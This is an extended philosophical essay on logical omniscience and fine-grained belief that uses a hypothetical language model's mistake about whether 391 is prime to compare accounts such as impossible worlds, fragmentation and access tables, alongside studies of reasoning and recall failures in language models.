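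Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to treat worlds as indistinguishable for a student if they differ only in facts she isn't aware of. The student who can't finish the proof then can't rule out some worlds in which x is not 30 degrees. The remedy works because they treat theorems of geometry as facts that could have been false. A tautology is true in every world, however we group the worlds, so a student who is aware of its parts would still know it. Applying the remedy to 391 would also require worlds in which 391 is prime.

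### Impossible worlds

Some logicians accept impossible worlds, which violate the laws of logic or mathematics. A system then knows φ if φ is true at every world it considers possible, including any impossible ones. If the only worlds our model considers possible are ones in which 17 times 23 is 391 and 391 is prime, it believes both claims. The coarse-grained standard does not allow ordinary false beliefs in arithmetic.

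Halpern and Pucella think that impossible worlds are a natural way to describe Alice, who doesn't know whether a certain number n is prime. She considers a world in which n is prime and a world in which it isn't, although one of these is impossible. If we used awareness instead, we would describe her using only the possible world and say that she isn't aware of the answer. That would represent her inability to compute the answer, but not the fact that she takes both answers seriously.

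The disadvantage is that we need to decide which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella say that philosophers have discussed the metaphysical status of these worlds at length but have said comparatively little about how to generate them. Suppose each world contains the whole numbers and a multiplication table. In a world where 391 is supposed to be prime, anyone who looked up 17 times 23 would find 391. Halpern and Pucella suggest that the agent often doesn't look at the worlds carefully. How carefully an agent can look depends on how much it can compute.

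### Topics and truthmakers

Hawke and colleagues distinguish equivalent truths by what they are about. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true in all the same cases but have different topics. On their account, a person's knowledge is divided into separate frames of mind. Someone knows φ in a frame of mind if φ is true at every world that frame leaves open and the frame's topic includes the topic of φ. You can therefore know that 113 guests attended a ball without knowing that the number of guests was prime, if your knowledge doesn't cover the topic of primes.

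This explains how a person who has never heard of composite numbers can know that 17 times 23 is 391 without knowing that 391 is composite, but it doesn't explain our model's mistake. On Hawke and colleagues' account, "not" and "or" add nothing to a topic, so "391 is composite or it isn't" has the same topic as "391 is composite". The model surely knows the first of these. (As Jago points out, you can know that babirusas either are or aren't mammals without knowing what a babirusa is.) So the topic is already part of the model's frame of mind. Since "391 is composite" is true at every world, the definition implies that the model knows it. Hawke and colleagues themselves say that someone can fully grasp "the number e is irrational" and still wonder whether it is true, but their definition mostly rules this out.

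*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) defines ignorance directly and faces the same difficulty. It counts a person as ignorant whether φ if they don't grasp φ's topic, or if φ is true at some of the worlds they consider possible and false at others. Its example, borrowed from Stalnaker, is King William III of England, who could think about war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. The definition handles this case well, but it implies that a student who understands "composite" cannot be ignorant whether 391 is composite, because 391 is composite at every possible world.

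Jago uses truthmakers, states that make a sentence true and are wholly relevant to its truth. He treats a person's total belief state as one large content. The person believes whatever is part of that content, in the way that "Jones is late" is part of "Jones and Smith are late". On this account, someone can believe p without believing "p or q", because the disjunction may introduce new subject matter.

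This has an appealing consequence for 391. We can read "391 is composite" as a long disjunction: 2 times 195 is 391, or 3 times 130 is 391, and so on through every pair of smaller numbers. The model believes one of the disjuncts, that 17 times 23 is 391, but need not believe the disjunction. However, Jago explains such failures in people by saying that they may lack a concept in the added part, and our model has all the concepts it needs. He admits that his account doesn't capture failures caused by limited time or memory. When he makes a bad move at chess, he has every relevant concept and his chess beliefs are all in one place, but he stops calculating and starts thinking about something else.

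### When the formal approaches can describe the same knower

Halpern and Pucella ask whether the choice of formal approach matters. They compare the syntactic approach, awareness, impossible worlds and algorithmic knowledge, on which a system knows the sentences for which its algorithm outputs "yes". They start from a known theorem that, for any finite set of sentences F, each approach can describe a system that knows exactly the sentences in F. With the syntactic approach, we make F the list. With algorithmic knowledge, we choose an algorithm that outputs "yes" for exactly the sentences in F. With impossible worlds, we let the system consider a single world at which exactly those sentences are true.

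The construction for awareness is stranger. We let the system consider no worlds possible, so that every sentence is trivially true at all the worlds it considers possible, and we make F the awareness set. None of the four approaches, then, imposes any connection between one item of knowledge and another, so all of them can describe a model that accepts "17 times 23 is 391" and "391 is prime" but not "391 is composite".

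A system that considers no worlds possible has ruled out even the actual world. Halpern and Pucella prove that the approaches differ in what they allow a system to know if we require it to consider at least one genuinely possible world. Under the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches, the system then cannot know both p and not-p, because both would have to be true at that world. The awareness approach still allows a system to know that it knows p without knowing p, since it may be aware of the sentence "I know p" but not of p itself. The impossible-worlds approach rules this out. The requirement does not affect the syntactic and algorithmic approaches, because they define knowledge without using worlds.

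Awareness models and impossible-worlds models differ more once probabilities are added. In an awareness model, equivalent sentences always have the same probability, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. An impossible-worlds model requires neither and can give a sentence any probability from 0 to 1. Suppose we want to describe a language model as giving "391 is prime" a probability of 0.7. If the possible worlds obey arithmetic, an awareness model must assign the sentence 0, while an impossible-worlds model can assign it 0.7.

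This freedom may be too much. Dogramaci, in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that probability theory no longer constrains rational belief if we replace the logically possible worlds with whatever worlds a person thinks possible, and so stop requiring certainty in all logical truths. Skipper, in *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents*, proposes keeping the laws of probability as a constraint while accounting for what an agent can infer.

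### Too much fineness

If we make the coarse-grained standard finer, we need to know when to stop. "391 is composite", "391 is not prime" and "391 est composé" could be three items of knowledge or one. The accounts disagree:

| Account | "391 is composite" and "391 is not prime" | "391 is composite" and "391 est composé" |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sentences | different | different |
| Structured propositions | different, if "not" contributes a part | same |
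| Awareness of concepts | known together, if the system has both concepts | known together, if both words express one concept |
| Impossible worlds | can differ | can differ, unless the worlds respect translation |
| Topics | same, if being prime and being composite are one topic | same |
| Truthmakers | same, if a pair of factors makes both true | same |

It can be useful to distinguish "composite" from "not prime". The number 1 is neither prime nor composite, so a learner who has been told that 391 is not prime must still notice that 391 isn't 1 to conclude that it is composite. Distinguishing an English sentence from its French translation seems less useful, because a mathematician who learned French would then count as learning thousands of new mathematical truths.

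In everyday talk about belief, we also ignore many differences in wording. Jago describes Anna, who tells Cath about her own poor eyesight and thinks of Cath as the hospital doctor who knows about eyes. We can say that Anna believes Cath is an ophthalmologist, although Anna wouldn't put it that way. Similarly, a model that never uses the word "composite" but reliably gives 17 as a divisor of 391 may well know that 391 is composite.

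Hawke and colleagues set two limits. Knowing a conjunction must involve knowing its parts, and knowing the axioms of arithmetic must not involve knowing all their consequences. They concede that these limits leave a lot of room. To choose a standard within them on principle, we would need a rule for when two representations have the same content. Differences of notation alone should not count as differences in content, but differences that take work to bridge should. The rule should also be independent of the answers we are trying to explain. If we say that "composite" and "not prime" differ in content for a model only because it answers questions about them differently, we have redescribed its answers without explaining them.

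If two representations had the same content whenever a competent thinker could get from either to the other in one easy step, a piece of simple arithmetic could have the same content as a difficult theorem. Sameness of content is transitive, so if A has the same content as B, and B has the same content as C, then A has the same content as C. A long chain of easy steps linking the arithmetic to the theorem would therefore give them the same content.

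### The collapse argument

Easy steps cause a similar problem for knowledge. Suppose you believe that it is raining and that it rains only if the streets are wet. If someone asks whether the streets are wet, you can say "yes" at once. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, use this as a test of logical competence. It is tempting to explain why you pass by saying that a competent believer believes whatever follows from their beliefs in one easy step. But then the believer believes everything that can be proved from their beliefs:

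1. The system believes certain premises, such as the axioms of arithmetic.
2. It believes whatever follows from its beliefs by one application of an easy rule.
3. A theorem q has a proof, which is a finite series of lines q₁, q₂, …, qₘ, ending in q. Each line follows from the premises and earlier lines by one easy rule.
4. From 1 and 2, the system believes q₁.
5. If it believes the premises and every line up to qₖ, then by 2 it believes qₖ₊₁.
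6. So it believes every line, including q.

The proof can be any length. The conclusion is slightly weaker than the coarse-grained standard, because it doesn't cover arithmetical truths that can't be proved from the axioms. But it implies that anyone who accepts the axioms and makes every easy inference already believes all the theorems.

Bjerring and Skipper show that impossible worlds don't avoid the problem. If a world includes every easy consequence of what is true there, it includes every provable consequence too. Some logicians require impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic, but then the believer accepts everything that follows in that logic, however long the proof. This approach would also misdescribe a computer program that proves theorems in ordinary logic until it runs out of memory, because the program is limited by its memory and not by a weak logic.

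### Replies to the collapse argument

The obvious reply is to reject the second premise. Rasmussen, who later published as Skipper, argues that we can't expect an agent with limited resources to obey any closure principle except the trivial one that whoever knows p knows p. But he adds that we can still expect such an agent to make simple inferences. A theory that allows an agent to believe any set of sentences doesn't distinguish a competent reasoner who hasn't yet proved a theorem from someone who can't reason at all.

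Jago compares the argument to the sorites paradox, in which grains are removed one at a time from a heap of sand. It seems that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, yet eventually there is no heap. In his view, some easy inference in a long proof must fail to preserve belief, but it is never determinate which one. This fits a person whose grasp of a long proof gradually fades. It is less helpful for our model, which accepts the product and explicitly denies the conclusion. Jago treats such behaviour as evidence that the speaker believes the conclusion to be false, or perhaps means something unusual by the words.

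Bjerring and Skipper argue that a competent believer must be able to reach each easy consequence of their beliefs within n steps of reasoning, but need not already believe it. When someone asks you whether the streets are wet, the question prompts you to infer that they are, and you come to believe it. In their formal model, the believer starts with impossible worlds that need not include any consequences of what is true there. Each world can then be extended with sentences that follow within n steps. The believer can come to believe q if every world can be extended to include q.

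This prevents the collapse because the steps add up. Suppose you can reach p in one step and "if p then q" in two. Getting from these to q takes one more step, for a total of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If n is 3, q is over the limit, even though each step is easy. You may still reach q if you have time to reason further or if a teacher leads you through the proof, but you would be acquiring new beliefs along the way.

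On this account, the model is a step or two away from believing that 391 is composite but does not yet believe it. That seems right, but the model still gives the wrong answer when someone asks whether 391 is prime. Bjerring and Skipper's definition requires only that *some* series of n steps leads to the conclusion, but to answer correctly the model also has to find such a series. The question doesn't mention 17 or 23, so the model has to pick out one product from the many it could recall. Bjerring and Skipper say that the ability to make simple inferences is fallible, so they could say that the model has the ability but failed to use it.

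Fallibility suggests another way to resist the collapse argument. A reasoner that gets each easy step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will get through a 300-step proof without error only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So a reasoner can be highly competent at each step without being competent at the whole proof.

Hawke and colleagues point out that reasoning can also destroy knowledge. In their example, Beth knows Theorem 1 because her reliable tutor told her. She also believes Theorem 2 because her reliable professor made a rare mistake. When she works out that the theorems are inconsistent, she concludes that her tutor might have been mistaken and sensibly suspends her belief in Theorem 1, so she no longer knows it. Similarly, if our model noticed that 391 can't be both prime and the product of 17 and 23, it might stop believing that 391 is the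 product. So being able to infer a truth from what one knows doesn't guarantee that one would know it after making the inference.

### Implicit and explicit belief

In his 1984 paper *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using both standards, one for each of two kinds of belief. A system explicitly believes what it actively holds to be true. It implicitly believes whatever follows from its explicit beliefs, so implicit belief is closed under entailment.

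Levesque modelled explicit belief using situations, in which a sentence can be true, false, neither or both. A system explicitly believes what is true in every situation compatible with its beliefs. It need not believe "p or not-p", because p may be neither true nor false in some of those situations. It can also believe p and "if p then q" without believing q. Levesque read "if p then q" as "not-p or q", which is true in a situation where p is both true and false, even if q isn't true there.

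So our model could explicitly believe that 17 times 23 is 391, and that if so, 391 is composite, while only implicitly believing that 391 is composite. But on Levesque's account, anyone who explicitly believes p also explicitly believes "p or q", for any q. Bjerring and Skipper count his approach among those that replace ordinary logic with a weaker one, so their objection about long proofs applies to it.

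Levesque's logic doesn't tell us which beliefs a physical system holds explicitly. In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that whether information is explicit depends on how quickly the system can get at it and use it. He thought it misleading to picture explicit beliefs, as we naturally do, as sentences written down inside the system, with other beliefs following from them. For example, "391" and "17 × 23" are two ways of writing the same number. The last digit of "391" tells you immediately that the number is odd, but you need "17 × 23" to tell immediately that it is composite.

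On Kirsh's view, a network can represent something explicitly without containing anything that looks like a sentence, and explicitness depends on both the form in which information is stored and the system that uses it. If a mathematician could easily read off from a network's state that 391 is composite, but the rest of the network can't use that state, the information isn't explicit for the network.

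### Networks that store no sentences

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a more radical doubt in their 1990 paper *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that everyday explanations treat beliefs as separate states, each of which can cause an action or another belief on its own. For example, you might have two beliefs that would each lead you to take an umbrella, but act on only one of them. If so, there must be a fact about which belief caused your action.

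Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a small neural network to classify 16 sentences as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". They trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". They could not point to any part of the first network that stored "Dogs have fur", because its weights jointly stored all 16 answers. The second network's weights differed from the first's throughout, so it was not the first network with a piece added. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition, as opposed to the others, caused a particular output. They argued that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

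If the argument applies to language models, it casts doubt on every conclusion in this section that depends on the model having one representation and lacking another. For example, we could not say that the model has stored the product but failed to use it when answering the question about primes, because the weights that encode the product also encode everything else.

One reply is that we can ordinarily talk of beliefs without assuming that each is a separate part inside the head. On a dispositional account, a system believes that 17 times 23 is 391 if it behaves in the right range of ways, however its memory is organised. This account lets us keep saying that the system has beliefs, but it gives up the idea that we can use a fine-grained standard to settle a dispute about the system's behaviour by looking inside it.

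Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel (1994) replied on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's own terms. They built a network in which the same units and connections encode several pieces of information, but only one piece is causally active in producing a given output. So pieces of information can share storage and still have separate effects.

The philosopher Andy Clark argued that Ramsey, Stich and Garon were looking at the wrong level of description, because networks with no obvious pattern in common in their weights can still share one in their activations. Researchers had trained several copies of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds, from different random starting weights. The copies ended up with very different weights, but their activations grouped the inputs in much the same way, for example by separating vowels from consonants.

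Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated an appeal to activations, and objected that activations are temporary, whereas you still believe that dogs have fur when you are thinking about something else. A defender of Clark's reply can say that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the right activations when the topic comes up. On this view, our model represents 391 as composite if processing "391" produces activations that group it with 15 and 91 rather than with the primes 389 and 397, and if this grouping affects the model's later output.

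## Knowledge that depends on how the question is put

In 1978 the philosopher Lawrence Powers described a puzzle about why some people can't name a four-letter English word ending in "eny", even though they know the word "deny" and how to spell it. When told the answer, they can honestly reply that they already knew it.

A fine-grained standard gives only a partial answer. It allows that people might know that "deny" ends in "eny" without knowing that some four-letter word ends in "eny", because these are different sentences. But people can also use a single fact to answer one question and fail to use it to answer another. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks for the name of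 the person in 23-H, he can't produce it. A list of Jack's beliefs, however finely divided, either includes the fact that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H or omits it, and neither list predicts both of his responses.

Elga and Rayo conclude that to predict what people will do, we have to specify what information is available to them for each task. The idea grew out of work by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker on minds whose beliefs are not unified in a single system.

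### Fragments

In his 1982 paper *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis reported that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but Lewis said that he had never believed all three together. One fragment of his beliefs included the direction of the street, another included the direction of the railway, and both included the claim that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he used different ones in different situations. When he put them together, he decided that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast–southwest.

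In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how Lewis might have behaved. When asked which way is north, Lewis points at right angles to the street if he is walking along Nassau Street, but along the track if he is on the train. Since he always treats the street and the track as parallel, no single consistent map of Princeton would lead him to give both answers.

Stalnaker used fragments to defend the coarse-grained standard. He took each fragment to be a set of possible cases, so a person believes everything that a fragment entails. But beliefs in separate fragments need not produce their joint consequences. Suppose that our hypothetical model has the product 17 × 23 = 391 in one fragment and the definition of "composite" in another. It could then have both without having the conclusion that 391 is composite. (Stalnaker would treat all of these as information about what sentences express,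 in line with his metalinguistic reply.)

Egan thinks that fragments are useful for more than avoiding logical omniscience. One of his examples is a person watching a film when a storm cuts off the power to the house. The television goes dark, so the person goes upstairs to check email instead and tries to switch on the computer. The person knew that computers need electricity, and it would be odd to deny it, but they didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

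### Access tables

Elga and Rayo represent a divided mind with an "access table". Each row pairs a situation in which the person has to act or answer with the information available to them there. Jack's table has one row for when he is given the name and asked for the apartment, and another for when he is given the apartment and asked for the name. Only the first row includes the fact about Beatrice Ogden.

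They compare this to a telephone book. Hackers in the early 1980s prized "reverse" books, which listed the same entries by number instead of name. The two books contain the same information, but you need the reverse book to find out quickly whose number you have.

An access table doesn't specify how a person stores the information. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from the computer scientist Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. So access tables, like Stalnaker's account of belief, let us compare people with language models.

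Suppose we ask our model four questions, each in a new conversation, and it answers as follows. The last column includes some false information because Elga and Rayo count it as information.

| Question | Answer | Information available for this task |
|---|---|---|
| What is 17 times 23? | 391 | The product is 391 |
| Is 391 divisible by 17? | Yes | 17 divides 391 |
| Which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 391? | There are none | 391 has no such factors (false) |
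| Is 391 prime? | Yes | 391 is prime (false) |

We can't describe this model well by saying either that it knows 391 is composite or that it doesn't. The first would make us wrongly expect correct answers to the last two questions, and the second would leave out its ability to recognise a factor when someone proposes one. Saying that it half knows doesn't help much, because that would apply equally well to a second model that says 391 isn't prime but also says 17 doesn't divide it. Yet the first model is better for checking a proposed factor, and the second for sorting primes from composites. Elga and Rayo make the same point with two eyewitnesses. One picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps an artist to sketch a man with no beard, and the other does the reverse.

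Elga and Rayo prefer to say that a system believes something when its table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief, though they admit that this is only a rough guide. They reject the rule that a system believes whatever is available to it on at least one row. By that rule, our model believes both that 391 is prime and that 17 divides 391.

The table also depends on how we divide up the rows. If every wording of every question has its own row, the table is just a record of the model's answers. Elga and Rayo want rows narrow enough to capture the differences in what a person does, but broad enough to give a systematic description. We could test the last row of our model's table by trying other products of two primes, such as 437 (19 × 23) and 493 (17 × 29). If the model calls these prime too, but recognises their factors when a question supplies them, the table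 describes a real pattern. If it gets them right, we may have found only a mistake about 391.

### How thinking changes the table

If anything could appear in any row of the table, someone could be sure that it is sunny and windy but doubt that it is sunny. In a second paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) try to rule this out without requiring people to know every logical truth. Each row now contains a coherent set of probabilities. In each row, the person must also have the obvious logical information about the sentences they are attending to there, such as that "it is sunny and windy" is true only if "it is sunny" is. Different rows can contain different logical information, so a person can be competent at logic without having all of that information available at once.

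Their example involves Dr Watson. Professor Moriarty arranges for someone to offer him a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

Here "&" means "and", "∨" means "or" and "¬" means "not". The sentence is a contradiction because its first part is true exactly when S is, its last part exactly when W is, and its middle part exactly when S and W are not both true. But Watson can't see this at a glance, so at first he gives the sentence some probability of being true.

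Watson decides to think the bet over. When he attends to a part of the sentence, he gains the logical information about that part, O. He then updates every row of his table by replacing each probability P(X) with P(X | O), the probability of X given O. After enough steps, every row gives the whole sentence a probability of 0, and he declines the bet. A language model that writes a chain of thought might make progress in a similar way.

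### Ordinary facts: recalling and recognising

Language models can be like Jack. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 and Llama on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the models assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. The "curse" is that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer questions that start from B.

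The researchers found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it was better at naming Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, than at naming her son. The results for real people are harder to interpret, because most texts that mention Pfeiffer are probably about Cruise. The test with invented facts avoids this problem, because the researchers controlled what the models had read about them.

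The answers missing in these tests are contingent facts rather than logical truths, since Tom Cruise could have had a different mother. It is necessarily true that if a woman is his mother, he is her son, and the models seem to have had no trouble with that. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt instead of the training data, models could reverse it. They knew how to reverse a fact but couldn't recall one from training when the question reversed its order.

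Later work found several ways to weaken or remove the effect. Lin and colleagues, in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), found that models trained in one direction could often correctly answer a reversed question if it was multiple-choice, at least when the training text put the name before the description. Egan gives a human parallel. Lucille can't say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* was called, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course."

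In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that models reversed facts far better when the facts were in the prompt than when they had learned them through ordinary finetuning. Finetuning worked better when the researchers added inferences that a model had drawn from the facts while they were in its prompt. The order of prediction also matters. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, instead of always predicting the next one. The model did better than GPT-4o at supplying the earlier line of a poem from the later one.

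Other tests keep the fact the same and change the wording. Kassner and Schütze found in 2020 that BERT, an early language model that fills in gaps, tended to complete "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with the same words. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues collected hundreds of paraphrased sentence patterns and found that the models of the time often gave different answers to different paraphrases. Those models are much weaker than current ones, but there is still reason to vary the question, because asking the same one a hundred times tells us about only one row of a model's table. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a reliable model must not only answer correctly but also keep its true beliefs when the context changes.

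*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tests whether models combine ordinary facts by asking them about A, "if A then B", and B. For example, a model that accepts that whales are mammals, and that if whales are mammals they have belly buttons, should accept that whales have belly buttons. The researchers counted only cases where the model accepted both premises, so that they could distinguish failing to combine two facts from lacking one of them. Larger Claude and Mistral models were somewhat more coherent, but the most coherent model was an older one, Claude 1.2.

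Even with that rule, the model's general ability to solve problems can hide its inconsistency. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, then checking whether the model's beliefs stay consistent as the conversation continues. One could run an arithmetical version by asking the model to choose any composite number below 400, and later asking whether that number has a factor other than 1 and itself.

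Tsujimura and colleagues found that making a model larger did not by itself make its beliefs more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text did, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors. So a model can become better at sticking to its beliefs while getting worse at reasoning from them, and a single consistency score could hide this.

### Logical truths: the same argument in different words

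A model can also fail when the prompt contains everything it needs. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, gave models two premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. One version goes:

- Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book.
- John isn't reading a book.
- Can we infer that Jane is watching a show?

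Another version replaces the first premise with "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book." In standard logic this is equivalent to the original premise, so the answer is yes in both versions. Logicians call the second version "modus tollens". In "modus ponens", the second premise is instead that Jane isn't watching a show, and the conclusion is that John is reading a book. To answer, a model needs to recognise the logical truth that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. It doesn't need to know anything about Jane or John.

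Wang and Shi used 1,000 pairs of everyday statements and also tested people. The table gives accuracy on three kinds of valid argument.

| Argument | Mistral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B | OpenAI o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" arguments | 96% | 61% | 90% | 69% |
| Modus ponens | 87% | 77% | 100% | 90% |
| Modus tollens | 2% | 52% | 78% | 63% |

For the Mistral and Llama models, accuracy means the right answer's average share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For o1, it means the share of sampled questions the model answered correctly, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

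Mistral 8x7B almost always accepted the "or" arguments and almost never accepted modus tollens, even though the "or" premise and the "if" premise mean the same thing. The result for o1 is less striking than it seems, because each figure combines plain arguments with arguments about what may be so and what is certain to be so. o1 made no mistakes on the plain arguments or on those about what may be so. All its errors came from the arguments about certainty, which require keeping track of phrases like "it is not certain that". So one of the stronger models of late 2024 already no longer had the problem with plain arguments.

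People also find modus tollens harder than modus ponens. This makes it harder to argue from such failures that language models, unlike people, don't really understand logic.

### Logical truths: changing the problem

Mathematics tests often change more than the wording. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Models' scores varied between sets of versions and generally fell when the numbers changed. The researchers also added remarks that sound relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

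Changing a name in a problem tests something different from changing a number. If we replace "Oliver" with "Maria", the mathematical truth the model has to recognise stays the same, so a different answer is a clear sign that its knowledge depends on the wording. If we replace 44 with 47, it has to recognise a different truth. A model could know that 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 without being able to add in general, just as a child might know only some of the times tables. Failure on the new numbers is therefore evidence against the model having a general method, but not against its knowing the original sum.

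In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues made two new versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. The original method still works in one version, but a small change in wording makes it fail in the other. On this second set, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower than on the originals, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. We'd expect some of that drop from anyone, since the new problems are harder. But applying the old method without checking whether it still works is a sign of poor understanding. Both models are from 2024, so we can't infer from these figures how often current models do this.

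### Consistency across several statements

According to *LogiConBench*, a benchmark submitted to a 2026 conference, the best models already scored above 95 per cent on earlier tests of logical consistency. The new benchmark generates two to five statements built from words like "and", "or" and "not". In the simpler task, the model sees a true or false label for each statement and must say whether the labels contradict each other. In the harder task, it must list every combination of labels without a contradiction. The number of combinations to consider rises from 4 with two statements to 32 with five.

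Across 14 models, average accuracy on the simpler task fell from 67 per cent with two statements to 60 per cent with five. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. Without worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell only from 90 to about 88 per cent. On the harder task, GPT-5 was by far the best model, but even with worked examples it gave a perfect list for only 41 per cent of problems with two statements and 16 per cent with five. Many other models scored close to zero, in some cases partly because they didn't write their answers in the required format, which GPT-5 almost always used.

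Some of these errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. Its published method works out which labels are compatible by following a chain of logical links between statements, and a chain can miss a connection. Take "Ann sings and Bob dances" and "Ann doesn't sing or Bob dances". If the chain runs only through "Ann sings", the method allows the first statement to be true and the second false. But if the first is true, Bob dances, so the second must be true as well. A model that correctly called those labels contradictory would lose a point. This could explain why, with five statements and no worked examples, GPT-5 was right 97 per cent of the time about labels that the benchmark classes as contradictory, but only 78 per cent of the time about those it classes as consistent. The figure of 16 per cent may therefore understate GPT-5's ability at logic, but confirming this would require an independent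 check of the answers.

### Two or three facts but not eight

Schwarz thinks fragmentation is promising but still too crude. People can usually combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail when they need seven or eight. If all eight facts are in one fragment, so is everything that follows from them, and the person should have no difficulty. If each fact is in its own fragment, the person shouldn't be able to combine even two. We could give the person a separate fragment for every group of three facts, which makes 56 fragments for eight facts, but then we would only be listing what the person can do.

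Bjerring and Tang turn the first half of this into a general argument. If one fragment contains both the premises of a proof and the rules of inference it uses, then by closure the fragment also contains the conclusion, however long the proof. The problem that Stalnaker raised about axioms and theorems therefore comes back. The fragmented thinker isn't omniscient overall, but within such a fragment still knows everything that its premises and rules can prove.

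Elga and Rayo can answer that a person attends to only a few sentences at a time, so no row need contain the whole proof. But this answer fits badly with their account of thinking. When Watson considers a step, he updates every row of his table on what he learns. Suppose he checks that A entails B, and an hour later checks that B entails C. Every row now includes both results, so every row assigns certainty to the claim that A entails C, even if he has never put the two together. By the same reasoning, anyone who had checked each line of a long proof separately would already know the theorem. Elga and Rayo call their account a toy model, set forgetting aside, and suggest that in a more general version Watson would not update some rows on the new information. That would avoid the result, but we would then need to know which rows he updates and why.

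### A limit on processing

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes instead that we fail to use information because of how our minds process representations, and that we don't need to suppose that our beliefs come in separate bodies.

The paper starts from Stalnaker's example of a simple machine that receives two whole numbers. One component determines whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together their states settle the parity of the sum, but nothing the machine does depends on whether the sum is odd or even. If we add a third component that compares these states, the machine can output "even" when they match and "odd" when they differ. The third component makes the machine's output depend on information that was already in the first two.

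The next machine tests whether one formula entails another. It applies a rule of inference repeatedly, starting from the first formula, and reports an entailment if it reaches the second before its time runs out. Such a machine could find that A entails B and that B entails C, but run out of time before finding that A entails C. It fails because the last test takes more steps, not because it has separate fragments. This easily explains Schwarz's case, since combining eight facts takes more work than combining two.

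The paper also finds a problem in Lewis's own example. If one fragment contained the beliefs that the street ran east–west and that the railway was parallel to it, that fragment would also contain the conclusion that the railway did not run north–south. Lewis should then have acted on that conclusion in some situations, but perhaps he never did. He may have believed both premises without ever drawing the conclusion.

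The weakness of this account is that it predicts very little until someone describes the processing. We can stipulate how an imaginary machine works and how much time it has, but for a person or a language model we have to find out. The paper acknowledges this and leaves it to empirical research. It also gives no general rule for when access to information amounts to belief, a difficulty that access tables share.

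### Which account the model data favour

The reversal experiments fit access tables very well. A fact connecting two things is available when the question names one of them but not when it names the other, and it is often available again when the question offers a choice of answers. Asking only whether the model knows who composed "Abyssal Melodies" would miss these differences.

But the way models process text best explains the pattern. A model that learns to predict the next word gets practice going from "Uriah Hawthorne" to "Abyssal Melodies", but not the reverse. A model that learns to fill gaps anywhere gets practice in both directions and does better on reversed questions. We needn't suppose that the first model has two bodies of belief, only one of which includes the composer. Access tables don't specify a mechanism, so Elga and Rayo could accept this explanation and still use the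 table to describe the effects.

The failures on logical truths are harder to explain by fragmentation. In Wang and Shi's tests, both premises are in the prompt, so the model can't have left one of them in another fragment. Mistral 8x7B handled the rule of inference well when the premise used "or" but failed when an equivalent premise used "if", which counts against the defense that the model lacks the rule. Elga and Rayo could reply that the second inference isn't obvious to this model, since they allow obviousness to vary from one thinker to another. But then what is obvious to a system depends on what it can work out from the sentences it is given, so the explanation would have to come from a theory of how it processes them.

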